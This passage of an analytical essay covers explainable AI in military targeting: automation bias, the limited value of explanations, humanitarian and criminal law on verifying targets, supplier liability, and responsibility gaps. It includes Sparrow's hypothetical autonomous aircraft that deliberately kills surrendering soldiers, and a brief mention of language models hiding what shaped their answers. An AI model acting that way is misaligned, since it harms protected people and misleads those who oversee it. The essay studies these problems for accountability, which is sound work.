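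Many of the trainees said they had stopped trusting the labels after the first mistake. That was sensible in this experiment, because wrong labels were as common as right ones. The advice about aircraft was equally uninformative on average. A good detector makes far fewer mistakes, so an operator who ignored it after the first one would lose a lot of useful information. Participants felt little urgency, and Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues recommend that future experiments set stricter time limits, show more ambiguous scenes, and use a system that is right about 80 per cent of the time.

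People make more automation bias errors with a system that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies, according to a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera that Kahn and her colleagues quote. Improving a detector may therefore make its operators less likely to catch the errors that remain.

### What explanations add

Most experiments that included explanations took place outside the armed forces. Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, concludes from them that explaining a recommendation has little effect on decisions, although he cites three studies that found otherwise. In experiments by Buçinca and colleagues and by Gajos and Mamykina, explanations did not reduce over-reliance, and in some cases they increased it. Both teams thought participants had paid little attention to the explanations. Miller and his colleagues also observed expert players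 of a board game using an AI assistant, and the players mostly ignored its explanations. Some changed their behaviour, but their decisions did not improve significantly.

People who do read explanations can become too confident. In one study Miller cites, this happened even when the explanations contained no useful information. Explanations also take effort to interpret, and Mohan noted of DARPA's programme that this could hinder users.

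Romeo and Conti's 2025 review of research on automation bias, as summarised by Kahn and colleagues, suggests that the most effective designs make people think critically about an output and verify it independently. Explanations that are simplistic or hard to follow can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

Buçinca and colleagues tested three ways to make people think about a machine's recommendation, which they call cognitive forcing. One is to have people commit to an answer before they see the machine's. The methods slightly reduced over-reliance, mainly by helping people disregard wrong recommendations, but did not significantly improve overall performance on the task. Participants least liked the designs that reduced over-reliance most, so an armed force that chose its displays by soldiers' preferences could easily pick a worse one.

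Explanations also don't prevent errors of omission, in which an operator fails to act because the system gave no alert. If a detector misses the bus outside a target, no box appears on the screen, so there is no output to explain. None of the three military experiments measured this kind of error, because participants always had something to judge.

### Whom explanations serve

In his 2024 article on explainable AI in the military, Wood doubts that explanations can help operators much. When a weapon works unsupervised, nobody reads its explanations during the mission. Reviewing them beforehand would not help much either, because the system's behaviour depends on details nobody can foresee, such as the angle at which it approaches a vehicle or the temperature that day. A list of every factor that might matter would be too long to use.

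If a person does supervise the system, a short explanation may leave out the factor that caused the error, but a full one takes too long to read in combat and may require an engineer's training to understand. Wood adds that an operator who has often seen the system perform well may come to treat its explanations as justifications, and so overlook a flawed one. The studies of over-confidence that Miller cites make this plausible.

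He also expects explanations to affect how armed forces train people. Officials may assume that anyone who reads explanations carefully can operate any system that provides them, and so cut the time soldiers spend learning how a particular system behaves. Explainability would then become a formality. He offers no measurements to support this prediction, but a defence ministry short of instructors would have an obvious motive to cut training in this way.

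The main objection to his view is that an operator cannot contest an output without knowing the reasons for it. A system might flag a man as a threat because of his telephone contacts. If it shows only a score of 0.9, the operator can accept the score or reject it on instinct. If it also shows that most of the score comes from six calls to one number, and she knows the number belongs to a pharmacy, she has grounds to object.

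Whether an explanation helps depends mainly on whether the operator can check it against information the model does not have. She can do this with the pharmacy, and the officer at the periscope could do it once a map had led him to look for a harpoon. It is much harder with a bright patch on a blurred radar image. The patch shows her where the model was sensitive, but she has no independent information with which to correct it. Wood's doubts apply mainly to cases like this, or when she has no time to look.

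In *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, Wood (2026) argues that trust can come from familiarity and does not depend on transparency, since people trust colleagues whose minds they cannot see into. He compares an operator to a dog handler, who does not know why the animal behaves as it does but senses when conditions may make it misbehave. Similarly, a pet's owner may trust it more than an animal psychologist would. Operators would train for a long time with one system and would be accountable for deciding to use it. Wood also suggests that people might trust a system more if it gave no explanations, because the lack of explanations would remind them to judge for themselves, whereas a few misleading ones could destroy their trust.

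The comparison is useful but limited. Wood concedes that knowing an animal doesn't necessarily make its owner good at predicting its behaviour, and that the owner also needs some technical knowledge. Handlers see the results of their decisions, while an operator may never learn whether the building she approved as a target was a weapons store. Without that feedback, long experience could increase her confidence more than her skill. A detector can also change more abruptly than a dog, because developers may retrain it every few weeks, and the operator's feel for the old version then no longer applies.

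### Evidence for and against the operator's own idea

Miller thinks the recommendation causes much of the trouble, because it draws attention to one answer, which the usual explanation then supports. He compares this kind of decision support to a friend called Bluster, who always tells you what he thinks the right decision is and justifies it. A second friend, Prudence, asks what you propose to do and gives you evidence for and against it. Miller wants decision support to work like Prudence, an approach he calls evaluative AI.

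The design follows a theory of how people explain a surprising observation. They think of a few possible causes, look for evidence that supports or undermines each, settle on one for the time being, and revise it if new evidence turns up. With Miller's tool, the user tries to explain the situation itself instead of having to explain the machine's output, as she would with a conventional tool.

A system could list evidence for and against an analyst's own hypotheses instead of classifying a building as a weapons store with a score of 0.93. An analyst who notices trucks arriving at the building every night might first propose that it is a weapons store. The system could list the trucks, a military label in the database and a chimney like those at known workshops as evidence for this, and the lack of guards and the people queuing outside each morning as evidence against it. She might then propose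 a bakery, which would explain the trucks, the chimney and the queue. The label would count against a bakery until she saw that it was two years old.

When Miller described the two friends in a talk, only three people out of more than 100 preferred Bluster. That is weak evidence, because the experiments on cognitive forcing showed that people may dislike the designs that help them most. His 2023 article is a position paper that supports the approach with earlier experiments and research on how experts decide, and sets out an agenda for studying it. It does not establish that operators would make fewer mistakes. Cognitive forcing also makes people think before they see a recommendation, so the results on it are encouraging, but its effects were small.

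The approach has its own weaknesses. An analyst who considers only military uses for a building will never ask for the evidence that it is a bakery. Miller allows the system to help people narrow down the options. It could also suggest options they have overlooked, but each suggestion brings it a little closer to making recommendations. The evidence also still comes from learned models, so if a detector treats roof vents as signs of a weapons store, "weapons-type roof" could appear in the list of evidence and look like an independent observation. People can also become fixed on their own ideas, as the Australian trainees' confidence in their wrong decisions suggests.

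Miller intends the approach for infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, when there is time to explore. This rules out a targeting cell that has 72 seconds for each decision, but the approach could suit the earlier stage, when analysts decide whether a building belongs on a target list. A log of the session would also be a useful record of which possibilities the analyst considered and what evidence she had seen against her conclusion.

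### Seconds, hours and months

An operator with only a few seconds to decide probably gains more from knowing when a model tends to fail than from an explanation of a single output. West Point cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the instructions described the adviser as extensively tested rather than still in testing. Whether the adviser was human or artificial made little difference to them. Participants from the general public hardly reacted to the description. This suggests that trained people can use information about reliability even in a hurry. For example, a display could show that developers tested the detector in deserts and that the present scene is a jungle.

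The operator would also benefit from forming her own view before she sees the system's. In both aircraft experiments, participants answered before they received any advice. On a platform like Maven, the box and the label can already be on the screen when she first looks at the picture. Automation bias may therefore be more common in practice than the cadets' low rate suggests, especially late in a long shift. A force could have operators judge a random sample of images before the boxes appear, which would take less time than doing so for every image and would show which operators have stopped looking at the images themselves.

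A commander with several hours to decide can read reports, question analysts and ask for alternatives. The most useful explanations for her are those she can follow up: the date and origin of each piece of evidence, the evidence against the proposed target, and a comparison with other courses of action. Such explanations would also help her meet her legal duty to verify targets. These claims rest mostly on argument, because the three experiments with military tasks tested members of the public, cadets and trainee officers, who all made quick decisions alone. Commanders work with staffs, whose members may correct one another's mistakes or may all defer to the system's output.

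Investigators have months to test an explanation, so most of Wood's objections do not apply to them. But an investigating board that sees a convincing heat map early may still stop looking for other causes, as an operator might. Its members could guard against this by listing the possible causes before they see the map and then testing each one.

Investigators also have to find out what the operator saw. Suppose the heat map of the bakery highlighted a truck, but later tests show that the detector had responded to the vent. The map misrepresents what the detector responded to, but it may still be why the operator approved the strike, because a truck beside a suspected weapons store looked convincing to her. If the software generated the map on request and did not save it, the investigators may conclude that she ignored a weak score, when she had trusted a bad explanation.

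## What the law requires a commander to know

Once an investigating board has established what the operator saw, it must still decide whether anyone broke the law. The answer depends on the body of law, because each has its own elements to prove. Suppose an opaque detector gives a bakery in a besieged city a score of 0.93 as a weapons store. A lieutenant looks at the image for 40 seconds and forwards the building to his colonel as a target. She approves the strike half an hour later, and the missile kills eleven civilians. Her staff had a test report showing that only 48 per cent of the detector's flags in such cities were right. A drone that was free all morning would have shown people queuing for bread, and nothing suggested that the supposed weapons were about to move.

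International humanitarian law, also called the law of armed conflict, governs attacks. Its main treaty on targeting is the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which some states, including the United States and Israel, have not ratified. Many of the protocol's rules still bind those states as customary law, which develops from what states consistently do because they believe the law requires it.

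### Verification and doubt

Article 57 of the Protocol requires those who plan or decide upon an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is military. "Feasible" usually means practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones. This duty is also customary law, so it would bind an American or Israeli colonel too. Kwik and Van Engers (2021), in *Algorithmic fog of war*, explain that commanders who act rationally and in good faith do not break the law through bad luck or a mistaken but reasonable expectation. Commanders must still consider all the information they ought to, including what their side knows about the reliability of its equipment.

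The colonel probably failed in this duty, since she had time to send the drone and did not. To show this, a court would need to know what information she had, what else she could have obtained and how long that would have taken. It would not need to know what happened inside the detector. If she had known that a roof vent produced the score, she would have had a specific reason to distrust it. The detector's opacity hid this from her, so nobody can fault her for not knowing it. But a commander who cannot find out the reason for a score has more reason to look for other evidence.

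The detector itself would have mattered more if the target had been a rocket launcher about to fire, with four minutes to decide and no drone nearby. The score might then have been the only evidence the commander could get. The dispute would be over whether it was reasonable to rely on this detector in this city, and its test record would be the best evidence on that.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which has a mandate under the Geneva Conventions to protect victims of war, worries about commanders who rely on the software's output alone. Its *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls such a person a human "rubber stamp". The ICRC accepts that decision support can help commanders spare civilians but insists that a human must determine whether an attack is lawful. Some lawyers disagree, arguing that Article 57 requires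 an analysis but does not specify who or what must perform it. That reading would not help the colonel, because neither she nor the software did the analysis.

Under Article 50 of the Protocol, an attacker who doubts whether a person is a civilian must treat that person as one. Article 52 has a similar rule for buildings that normally serve civilian purposes, such as houses and schools, and it clearly covers a bakery. A flag that is right 48 per cent of the time leaves plenty of doubt, but a commander who sees a score of 0.93 on a screen can easily overlook it, so the test report is again the crucial evidence.

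Neither article sets a percentage. When Britain ratified the Protocol, it declared that it understood the rule on persons to apply only in cases of substantial doubt. Whether the presumption binds states outside the treaty is less settled. The Pentagon long denied that it was customary law, but since July 2023 its *Law of War Manual* has told commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. Wood expects Article 50 to affect system design, with armed forces that act in good faith setting cautious thresholds that miss more real targets but raise fewer false alarms.

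Even if the building had been a weapons store, the attack could still have been unlawful. Article 57 also forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the anticipated military advantage, so the colonel needed an estimate of how many people were in and around the building. Because words such as "expected" and "anticipated" concern what a commander can foresee, Kwik and Van Engers infer that she needs a reasonable understanding of how a system will behave in the situation at hand. But they think it unrealistic to ask her to interpret an algorithm while lives are at stake.

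They would rather have developers make systems interpretable early on, so that testers can find weaknesses and warn users. One of the main causes of the 2003 Patriot accidents was that too little effort went into finding the system's weaknesses during design, so the operators did not know about them and could not compensate.

### Review before use

Article 36 makes such testing a legal matter. A state that develops or acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Lawyers disagree about whether states outside the Protocol must also hold a formal review, though the United States has reviewed its weapons under its own rules since the 1970s. The disagreement matters less because a weapon that is indiscriminate by nature is unlawful for every state, with or without a review. A weapon is indiscriminate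 if users cannot direct it at a specific military target or cannot limit its effects.

Whether a weapon is indiscriminate can depend on where its users intend to fire it. Kwik and Van Engers cite the M-87 Orkan, a rocket system that the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia regarded as indiscriminate because its users could not aim it at specific targets in Zagreb. Reviewers can approve a system with conditions. For example, they might allow the detector near a large base, where 91 per cent of its flags would be right, and forbid it in the city.

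It is less clear that Article 36 covers the colonel's software. The detector only draws a box on a map, so it is not a weapon. The ICRC relies on the word "method" to argue that the duty extends to systems that influence how forces use their weapons. It adds that states "should" review decision-making systems that affect the use of weapons, which sounds more like a recommendation than a statement of settled law. The broad reading makes sense for a targeting platform, because its recommendation can determine where the missile lands. But it would be hard to show that a government that rejected this reading had broken an agreed rule.

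Opacity makes it hard for reviewers to guarantee that a system will perform in the field as it did in tests. Nobody can list every scene in which a detector might fail, and if the developers retrain the detector after the review, the approval covers a version that is no longer in use. Reviewers can still measure error rates, describe the test conditions and set limits on use. An inquiry can also establish whether a review took place and whether its warnings reached the colonel's staff, without technical analysis.

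The ICRC goes much further on autonomous weapons. Its 2025 submission argues that users who cannot understand, predict or explain a weapon's output lack control over its effects, which makes the weapon indiscriminate by nature. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) is slightly more cautious, stating in its summary that opacity "potentially" has this result. This is the ICRC's reading of existing law, and not all states share it. SIPRI (2023), a Swedish conflict and arms research institute, considers it well established that the law permits only limited reliance on autonomous weapons, but notes that the limits remain debated. The ICRC also wants a treaty that expressly bans unpredictable weapons. According to JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026), the ICRC and the United Nations were still calling for binding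 rules in August 2026.

None of this makes the colonel's detector unlawful in itself. The 2026 paper expressly excludes decision support systems, and for good reason. The colonel could have checked the building before the missile flew, whereas the user of an autonomous weapon may not know which building it will hit.

### Individual crimes

A commander can breach Article 57 without committing a war crime. The Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court (ICC), makes it a crime to intentionally direct an attack against civilians or civilian objects. Article 30 of the statute requires both intent and knowledge unless another provision sets a different standard. A person intends a consequence if she means to cause it or is aware that it will occur "in the ordinary course of events". She has knowledge of a circumstance, such as a building's civilian use, if she is aware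 of it.

The colonel meant to destroy the building but believed that it held weapons. An honest mistake of this kind negates the mental element even if it was careless, so a conviction for this crime would be very unlikely. The outcome would be the same if she had misread an address on a paper map. Her sincere belief is the obstacle to a conviction, and a perfect explanation of the score would not remove it.

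Opacity makes it harder to prove that a commander knew about a system's flaw. Suppose the prosecution alleges that she knew a detector confused bakeries with weapons stores and used it to hit bakeries on purpose. If even the developers were unaware of the confusion, nobody could prove that she had foreseen it. Kwik and Van Engers warn that opacity could thus shield users and designers by keeping them ignorant.

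Prosecutors can still prove intent from what people said and did. Kwik and Van Engers discuss the American case of Michael Coscia, a trader whose program placed false orders to manipulate the market. The court relied heavily on testimony that he had asked for the program to work this way. If he had only asked for maximum profit, and the false orders had resulted from a model's training, proving intent would have been much harder. In the colonel's case, comparable evidence might be an email in which she asked for a lower threshold after her staff had complained about false alarms.

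Many legal systems also punish recklessness, which means knowingly taking a serious risk. International courts have disagreed about whether recklessness is enough to convict. ICC judges accepted a version of it in the Lubanga case in 2007, but another panel rejected it in the Bemba case in 2009, as did the judges who convicted Lubanga in 2012. The Yugoslav tribunal took a broader view in its 2003 judgment on the siege of Sarajevo, holding that "wilfully" attacking civilians includes doing so recklessly but not negligently.

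Under the broader standard, the test report would count against the colonel if she had read it, because she would have known that more than half of such flags were wrong and still attacked without using the available drone. If her staff never showed it to her, a prosecutor could at most call her negligent. Kwik and Van Engers argue that even a recklessness charge fails if the user operates in complete obscurity. They are right, but complete obscurity must be rare, since anyone who has worked with a detector for a week has seen it make mistakes. Wood and Rebera add that deploying an unpredictable system may itself be negligent if its users can foresee dangerous outcomes.

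Repeated approvals would make her position worse. If she had approved ten flags on the score alone, and the errors were independent, the chance that all ten buildings were military would be less than one in a thousand (0.48¹⁰). A prosecutor could therefore argue that she was aware her strikes would hit civilian buildings in the ordinary course of events, even if she did not know which ones. The defence would reply that she intended every strike to hit a military target. It is uncertain which argument a court would accept, but neither depends on how the detector arrived at its scores.

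Prosecutors must also show that the accused caused the result. Kwik and Van Engers note that if a gust of wind carries a missile aimed at a military radio station into the apartments next door, the law still treats the person who launched it as the cause. Most legal systems also require that a reasonable person could have foreseen the result. With an opaque system, a court may not know whether a vent, smoke or an enemy trick led to the error, and so whether anyone could have foreseen it. That uncertainty hardly helps the colonel, because the missile hit the building she had approved. It would matter more if an autonomous weapon had selected the bakery, or if the defendant were the engineer who trained the detector.

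### Commanders and their subordinates

Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, commanders can also be responsible for crimes committed by forces under their effective command and control. The prosecution must show that the commander knew or should have known about the crimes, that she did not take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish them, and that they resulted from her failure to control her forces properly. "Should have known" is easier to prove than intent, so the article seems to fit a colonel who let a faulty detector run.

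However, Article 28 applies only when a subordinate has committed a crime. The detector has no criminal intent, and the commander cannot discipline it or hand it over to a prosecutor. Kwik and Van Engers dismiss proposals to hold the machine accountable, because the Geneva Conventions refer to "persons" and place obligations on people, not on their tools.

The lieutenant is a subordinate, but if he made an honest mistake, he has not committed a war crime, and the colonel is not liable under Article 28, however poorly she supervised him. If he had recognised the bakery and forwarded it anyway to meet a daily quota, prosecutors could ask whether she should have known, perhaps because the log showed him approving a target every few seconds. Opacity has little effect on these elements. It matters mainly if the lieutenant claims that he trusted the score, because investigators who do not know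 what the system showed him will find that claim hard to refute.

National military law can punish some carelessness that international criminal law does not. In the United States, a court-martial can convict an officer of dereliction of duty through neglect, without proof that she wanted to harm civilians. The Pentagon would contradict itself if it accepted the software as an excuse, since one of its officials told Lyngaas that operators and their commanders are accountable for whether they use AI tools lawfully.

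### The state's own duties

The colonel's government is more legally exposed than she is. A state is responsible under international law if conduct attributable to it breaches one of its obligations. The colonel's conduct is easily attributed to the state because she is a member of its armed forces, and nobody has to prove criminal intent. The breach would be the failure to verify the target, and the evidence is again the available drone, the test report and the lack of urgency. Lawyers disagree about whether an honest and reasonable mistake would also put the state in breach of the rule against attacking civilians. The system's opacity could make it hard to tell whether such a mistake was reasonable.

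The families would still need a court that could hear their case. Foreign courts generally grant a state immunity for the acts of its armed forces, and the International Court of Justice hears only disputes between states that have accepted its jurisdiction. These limits would apply equally if the detector had been a printed list of rules.

Opacity interferes most with the duty to investigate. The Geneva Conventions oblige states to prosecute grave breaches, the most serious violations, and to suppress all others. Kwik and Van Engers take suppression to include finding out why a weapon failed and preventing the failure from happening again. If several systems share the same algorithm, all of them have to be corrected. Without knowing about the vent, investigators could not tell which other systems or buildings were at risk.

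A force that cannot find the cause of an error can still comply with the law. Kwik and Van Engers write that users who cannot correct an error must withdraw the weapon, and the same reasoning would let a force ban the detector from cities. Opacity therefore does not excuse the state from acting, but it makes the response less precise, since the force may have to give up a useful tool to remove one defect.

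### Suing the supplier

The families might instead sue the company that built the detector. In the United States, the federal government is immune from claims arising from combatant activities in wartime, and lower courts had extended similar protection to contractors. The U.S. Supreme Court narrowed that protection in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026). An employee of a Fluor subcontractor at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan, who was working for the Taliban, had built a suicide bomb partly with tools from the base. The explosion permanently disabled a soldier, Winston Hencely, who sued Fluor for poor supervision. Six of the nine justices held that federal law did not bar his claims, because the government had neither ordered nor authorised the conduct he complained about.

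The majority built on *Boyle* (1988), a case about a helicopter with an escape hatch that opened outwards. Under *Boyle*, a supplier is protected from a claim over a design defect if the government approved precise specifications, the equipment conformed to them, and the supplier warned the government of the dangers involved. But if the government orders an air conditioner and specifies only its cooling capacity, the supplier generally remains liable for a missing safety feature.

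A learned detector looks more like the air conditioner. The contract may specify its accuracy and speed, but no official will have specified that roof vents should raise the score. By this reasoning, opacity could weaken the supplier's defence, because the government can hardly have approved a feature that nobody knew about. The defence would be stronger if officials had chosen the training images and the threshold.

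A claim that the army attacked the wrong building challenges a military decision, and the majority assumed that federal law might still bar such claims. The families would do better to argue that the detector was defective, but they would have to prove that the defect produced the flag and that the flag led to the strike. The model's opacity makes it hard to prove that the defect produced the flag, though tests on roofs with and without vents could supply the evidence if the company had to hand over the model. Proving that the company never tested its detector in cities would be easier because it requires only the test records.

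Such records may be secret. In his dissent, Justice Samuel Alito warned that Fluor might demand sensitive government documents and cross-examine commanders about wartime policy. In a suit over a targeting system, the government could invoke the state secrets privilege, which lets it withhold evidence and can end a case. Hencely was also an American soldier suing over an injury on an American base, whereas families in a bombed city would first have to argue about whether an American court could hear their case and which country's law applied.

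### A lower error rate or an explanation

Armed forces may have to choose between accuracy and explanations when they buy a system. Suppose a city has 10,000 buildings, of which 100 are military. The colonel's opaque detector and an explainable one would each find 90 of the military buildings, but the opaque detector would wrongly flag 1 per cent of the civilian buildings and the explainable one would wrongly flag 5 per cent.

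| | Opaque system | Explainable system |
|---|---|---|
| Military buildings flagged | 90 | 90 |
| Civilian buildings flagged | 99 | 495 |
| Correct flags | 48% | 15% |
| Review time at ten minutes per flag | 31.5 hours | 97.5 hours |

The opaque system shows operators 396 fewer civilian buildings. If fresh drone images and other ordinary checks catch the same share of errors in both systems, the explanations would have to expose 80 per cent of the explainable system's remaining errors for it to match the opaque one. For example, if ordinary checks caught half, about 50 errors would remain with the opaque system and about 248 with the explainable one, and the explanations would have to expose 198 of those 248. The experiments on explanations give little reason to expect that. The explainable system also takes three times as long to review, and tired operators may stop looking carefully.

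The case for the explainable system starts with the limits of the 1 per cent figure, which is an average under test conditions. The rate could be ten times as high in a city with unfamiliar roofs, and the errors may be concentrated, so that the 99 buildings include nearly every bakery. If reviewers can see that a vent raises the score, they can object before anyone uses the system, and a single correction may remove many errors. If one feature caused 400 of the 495 false flags and engineers removed it without creating new errors, 95 would remain, compared with 99 for the opaque system. Engineers might find the same fault in the opaque system by experiment, but probably more slowly and perhaps only after a strike.

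Kwik and Van Engers argue in *Performance or Explainability?* (2023) that the law sets a minimum for both performance and explainability, and that once a system meets both, performance should come first. If both detectors meet the minimums, the force should therefore choose the opaque one, which makes fewer errors, over the explainable one. A detector that fails either minimum should be ruled out, however well it does on the other.

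The minimums are hard to locate because the guidelines are qualitative. The 2021 article concludes that a fully opaque weapon could not meet a state's obligations, but it also recognises degrees of opacity. A detector that allows even a rough ranking of what influenced its score is less opaque than one that allows none. Whether such a ranking is enough would depend partly on whether it reflects what actually influenced the score.

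The ICRC would give explanation more weight in autonomous weapons. It wants to ban any whose users cannot understand, predict and explain how they work and what effects they have, and a 1 per cent error rate would not exempt the opaque system. The explainable system would not qualify for this city either, because the ICRC would restrict autonomous weapons to places without civilians. Its 2025 submission would also limit their targets to objects that are military by nature, such as radars and warships, which excludes a building that becomes military only because somebody stores weapons in it.

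Wood's view that soldiers mainly need predictability fits the duties before an attack better than the duty to investigate afterwards. If the 1 per cent figure came from tests in this city and the staff checked every flag against independent evidence, the opaque system would be the better choice for the colonel. Without those checks, neither system would be good enough, because most of the buildings either one flagged would be civilian.

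## The argument that opacity leaves no one responsible

A court could acquit the colonel who approved the strike on the bakery without settling whether she deserved blame. Some philosophers think that with certain machines nobody would deserve it. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argues this about machines that learn, and Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, argues something similar about autonomous weapons. Combined and applied to opaque models, their reasoning runs as follows:

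1. A person is to blame for a harm only if she could foresee and control it.
2. Nobody can foresee or control the particular errors of an opaque learned system.
3. So nobody is to blame for the harm those errors cause.
4. Killing in war is permissible only if others can justly hold someone responsible for it.
5. So armed forces may not use such systems to kill.

Neither Matthias nor Sparrow defends every claim on the list. Matthias supplies the claims about foresight and control, but he thinks modern societies can't do without learning machines, so he wants morality and law to adapt. Sparrow supplies the claims about war and opposes using such weapons, but he thinks nobody would be to blame because the machine makes its own choices, not because it is hard to understand.

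### What a person has to foresee

Matthias holds that people have control if they know the relevant facts and can freely choose between alternatives. A manufacturer passes control, and responsibility with it, to the user by describing in an operating manual what the machine will do. A man who burns down his house with an ordinary candle is to blame, but the manufacturer is to blame if the candle explodes. Nobody can write a complete manual for a machine that keeps learning. Matthias gives the example of a lift that adjusts itself to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since it left the factory.

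The lift is a poor model for a detector whose weights stay fixed between updates, since developers can test the exact version that soldiers will use. Wood adds that people often expect too much predictability. Nobody can predict what a drone will do while it maps an unknown tunnel, because nobody knows what is in the tunnel, and the same is true of a soldier or a very simple program. Users instead need to know what the drone would do if it met a given obstacle.

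Another of Matthias's arguments does apply to fixed networks. Testers can't look up what information a network contains or, more importantly, what it lacks. The bakery detector might have passed every test with pictures of weapons stores without anyone discovering that it could not tell their roofs from a bakery's.

The usual objection is that blame doesn't require foresight of the particular error. A drunk driver doesn't know which pedestrian he will hit, but we blame him because he knowingly took that type of risk. An officer who knew that only 48 per cent of the detector's flags were right, and approved 20 of them unchecked, should expect to hit about ten civilian buildings. Sparrow accepts this reasoning for simpler weapons. An officer who orders long-range artillery fire accepts that some shells will land off target, and remains responsible for the people they kill. He also thinks that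 if a manufacturer has disclosed a weapon's limitations, responsibility passes to whoever uses it anyway.

Matthias anticipates the objection and rejects it. He writes that even if 97 per cent of lifts run close to their best performance, that does not guarantee against errors, so it cannot settle who is responsible when one occurs. The figure does not identify which lift will fail, but people can be reckless without knowing whom they will hurt. Error rates are what they need to judge how much risk they are imposing on others.

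Responsibility is harder to assign when everyone took a reasonable risk. Matthias describes a program that checks for lung cancer where no specialist is available. Its programmers made it report cancer in uncertain cases because a false alarm is less dangerous than a missed tumour, and he thinks it would be unfair to blame them for the false alarms if they had stated the program's limits. In target detection, the false alarm is the more dangerous error, since it can kill people who never agreed to the risk. Even so, a force could test a weapon thoroughly, use it cautiously and still make mistakes. If the weapon errs once in 1,000 engagements, the chance of at least one error in 2,000 is 86 per cent (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰), even though nobody may have been careless in any of them.

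Opacity matters most when nobody knew about the kind of error that occurred. Suppose the engineers had tested the detector on hundreds of roofs but had never thought of vents. People would probably deserve much less blame for an error caused by a vent, because knowing that detectors have undiscovered faults would not have helped them avoid that particular one. That knowledge is still relevant to the decision to use the detector at all, since anyone who uses one accepts its undiscovered faults too. The claim about foresight therefore seems true of some errors of opaque systems, but false of the many errors whose type and frequency people knew or could have found out.

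### Sparrow's robot and the child soldier

Sparrow imagines an autonomous aircraft that bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The aircraft knows they are surrendering and kills them deliberately, perhaps because guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. He considers three candidates for blame. The programmers built a machine that can learn and choose for itself, so blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their adult children do. The commanding officer's orders influenced the machine but did not determine what it did. The third candidate is the machine itself, but it is hard to see how anyone could punish it.

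Sparrow argues that cutting a machine's wages, locking it up or giving it electric shocks would be punishment only if the machine suffered in a way that could move people to sympathy or remorse. Such a machine would count morally as a person, so losing it in battle would be as bad as losing a soldier, which would defeat the purpose of sending machines to war. For the foreseeable future, he expects robots to be more like child soldiers, who are independent enough to escape their commanders' control but too immature to be blamed for what they do.

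Wood thinks this comparison exaggerates how unpredictable a lawful weapon could be, because the law already bans indiscriminate ones. The argument is also hard to apply to the systems that armed forces have now, because a detector that scores a bakery 0.93 has no purposes of its own, however opaque it is. Sparrow himself says that existing autonomous weapons are still comparable to other long-range weapons that can go astray. A planning agent that picks its own intermediate steps comes somewhat closer to his imagined aircraft, but people still choose the goal and the penalties. For present systems, the case for a responsibility gap rests mainly on Matthias's point about errors that nobody could foresee.

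### People as black boxes

If a hidden decision process ruled out responsibility, people might not be responsible for their own decisions either. In *I, Black Box*, Kovite (2019), a military lawyer, argues that people understand their own decisions much less than they believe. She disputes the idea that commanders lose an important kind of insight when algorithms replace soldiers.

She describes an experiment in which students memorised pairs of words. Those who had learned the pair "ocean-moon" were about twice as likely to name Tide when asked for a brand of detergent, but they said they named it because they liked the box or their mother used it. In another experiment, people chose the more attractive of two women from photographs, and the experimenter sometimes handed them the wrong photograph and asked for their reasons. They noticed the switch only a quarter of the time, and otherwise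 confidently explained a choice they had not made.

Kovite connects this to two American strikes in Afghanistan. In 2011, soldiers who had been attacked every day for a week mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for armed men digging a fighting position, and their commander authorised an air attack. In 2015, a gunship crew preparing to fire on a building in Kunduz asked whether the people outside might be civilians. The answer from the ground was that the Taliban controlled the compound, so the nine people there were hostile. The building was a Doctors Without Borders hospital, and the attack killed about 40 civilians.

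She thinks a well-designed algorithm would be less likely to make such mistakes and could explain its decisions better. Her confidence about explanations now looks premature, because later tests have found language models omitting what influenced their answers, as the students did. An algorithm trained on a week of attacks could also learn to identify attackers where there are none.

Her comparison is still a good reply to the claim that opacity alone removes responsibility. We can blame a soldier without reading his brain. Matthias says in a footnote that people invented examinations and psychological tests because they cannot look into one another's heads. We hold the soldier responsible because he can respond to reasons. The man on the ground at Kunduz could have treated the crew's question as a reason to look again, and he could be made to answer for not doing so.

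A detector cannot be held responsible, so the question is whether the people who use it can be, and they may be worse at anticipating its errors than a sergeant is at anticipating his soldiers'. Armies have long experience of fear, exhaustion and revenge, and they train and supervise people accordingly, but they have much less experience of software that confuses a roof vent with a weapons store. The colonel therefore still faces the problem of unforeseeable errors, even though human minds are opaque too. The comparison does show, however, that she needs to know reliably what to expect from the detector more than she needs to see how it works.

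### Taking responsibility

Some responsibility comes with a position. A ship's captain answers for a grounding even if he was asleep when it happened, and a force could appoint someone to answer for an opaque system in the same way. Some philosophers have suggested that a person of high standing could agree in advance to accept blame for whatever an autonomous weapon does. But agreeing to take the blame doesn't make someone guilty, just as an innocent man who volunteers to go to prison is still innocent.

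Maximilian Kiener proposed a more modest version in *Can we Bridge AI's Responsibility Gap at Will?* (2022). He argues that people can make themselves answerable for harm an AI system causes, even after the fact, by declaring that they take responsibility, much as they can consent by saying so. They then owe the victims an account, whether or not they were at fault. A general could do this for the families of those killed in the bakery. But nothing forces her to, and if nobody knows about the vent, she will be able to explain little about why the building was on the list. Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby propose sharing the task for black-box systems in hospitals, which they call "shared responsibilization", in *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* (2023).

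Wood would make a handler responsible for the AI system. The handler of a combat dog is responsible if it bites the wrong person, because judging when to take off the muzzle is a central part of the job. Wood wants the AI system's handler to be present while developers train it, to try to trick it into failing, and to refuse a strike that seems too dangerous for civilians. The handler would also help investigate its errors and have a say in its retraining. This proposal is stronger than picking someone to blame, because the handler gains some of the foresight and control that Matthias requires.

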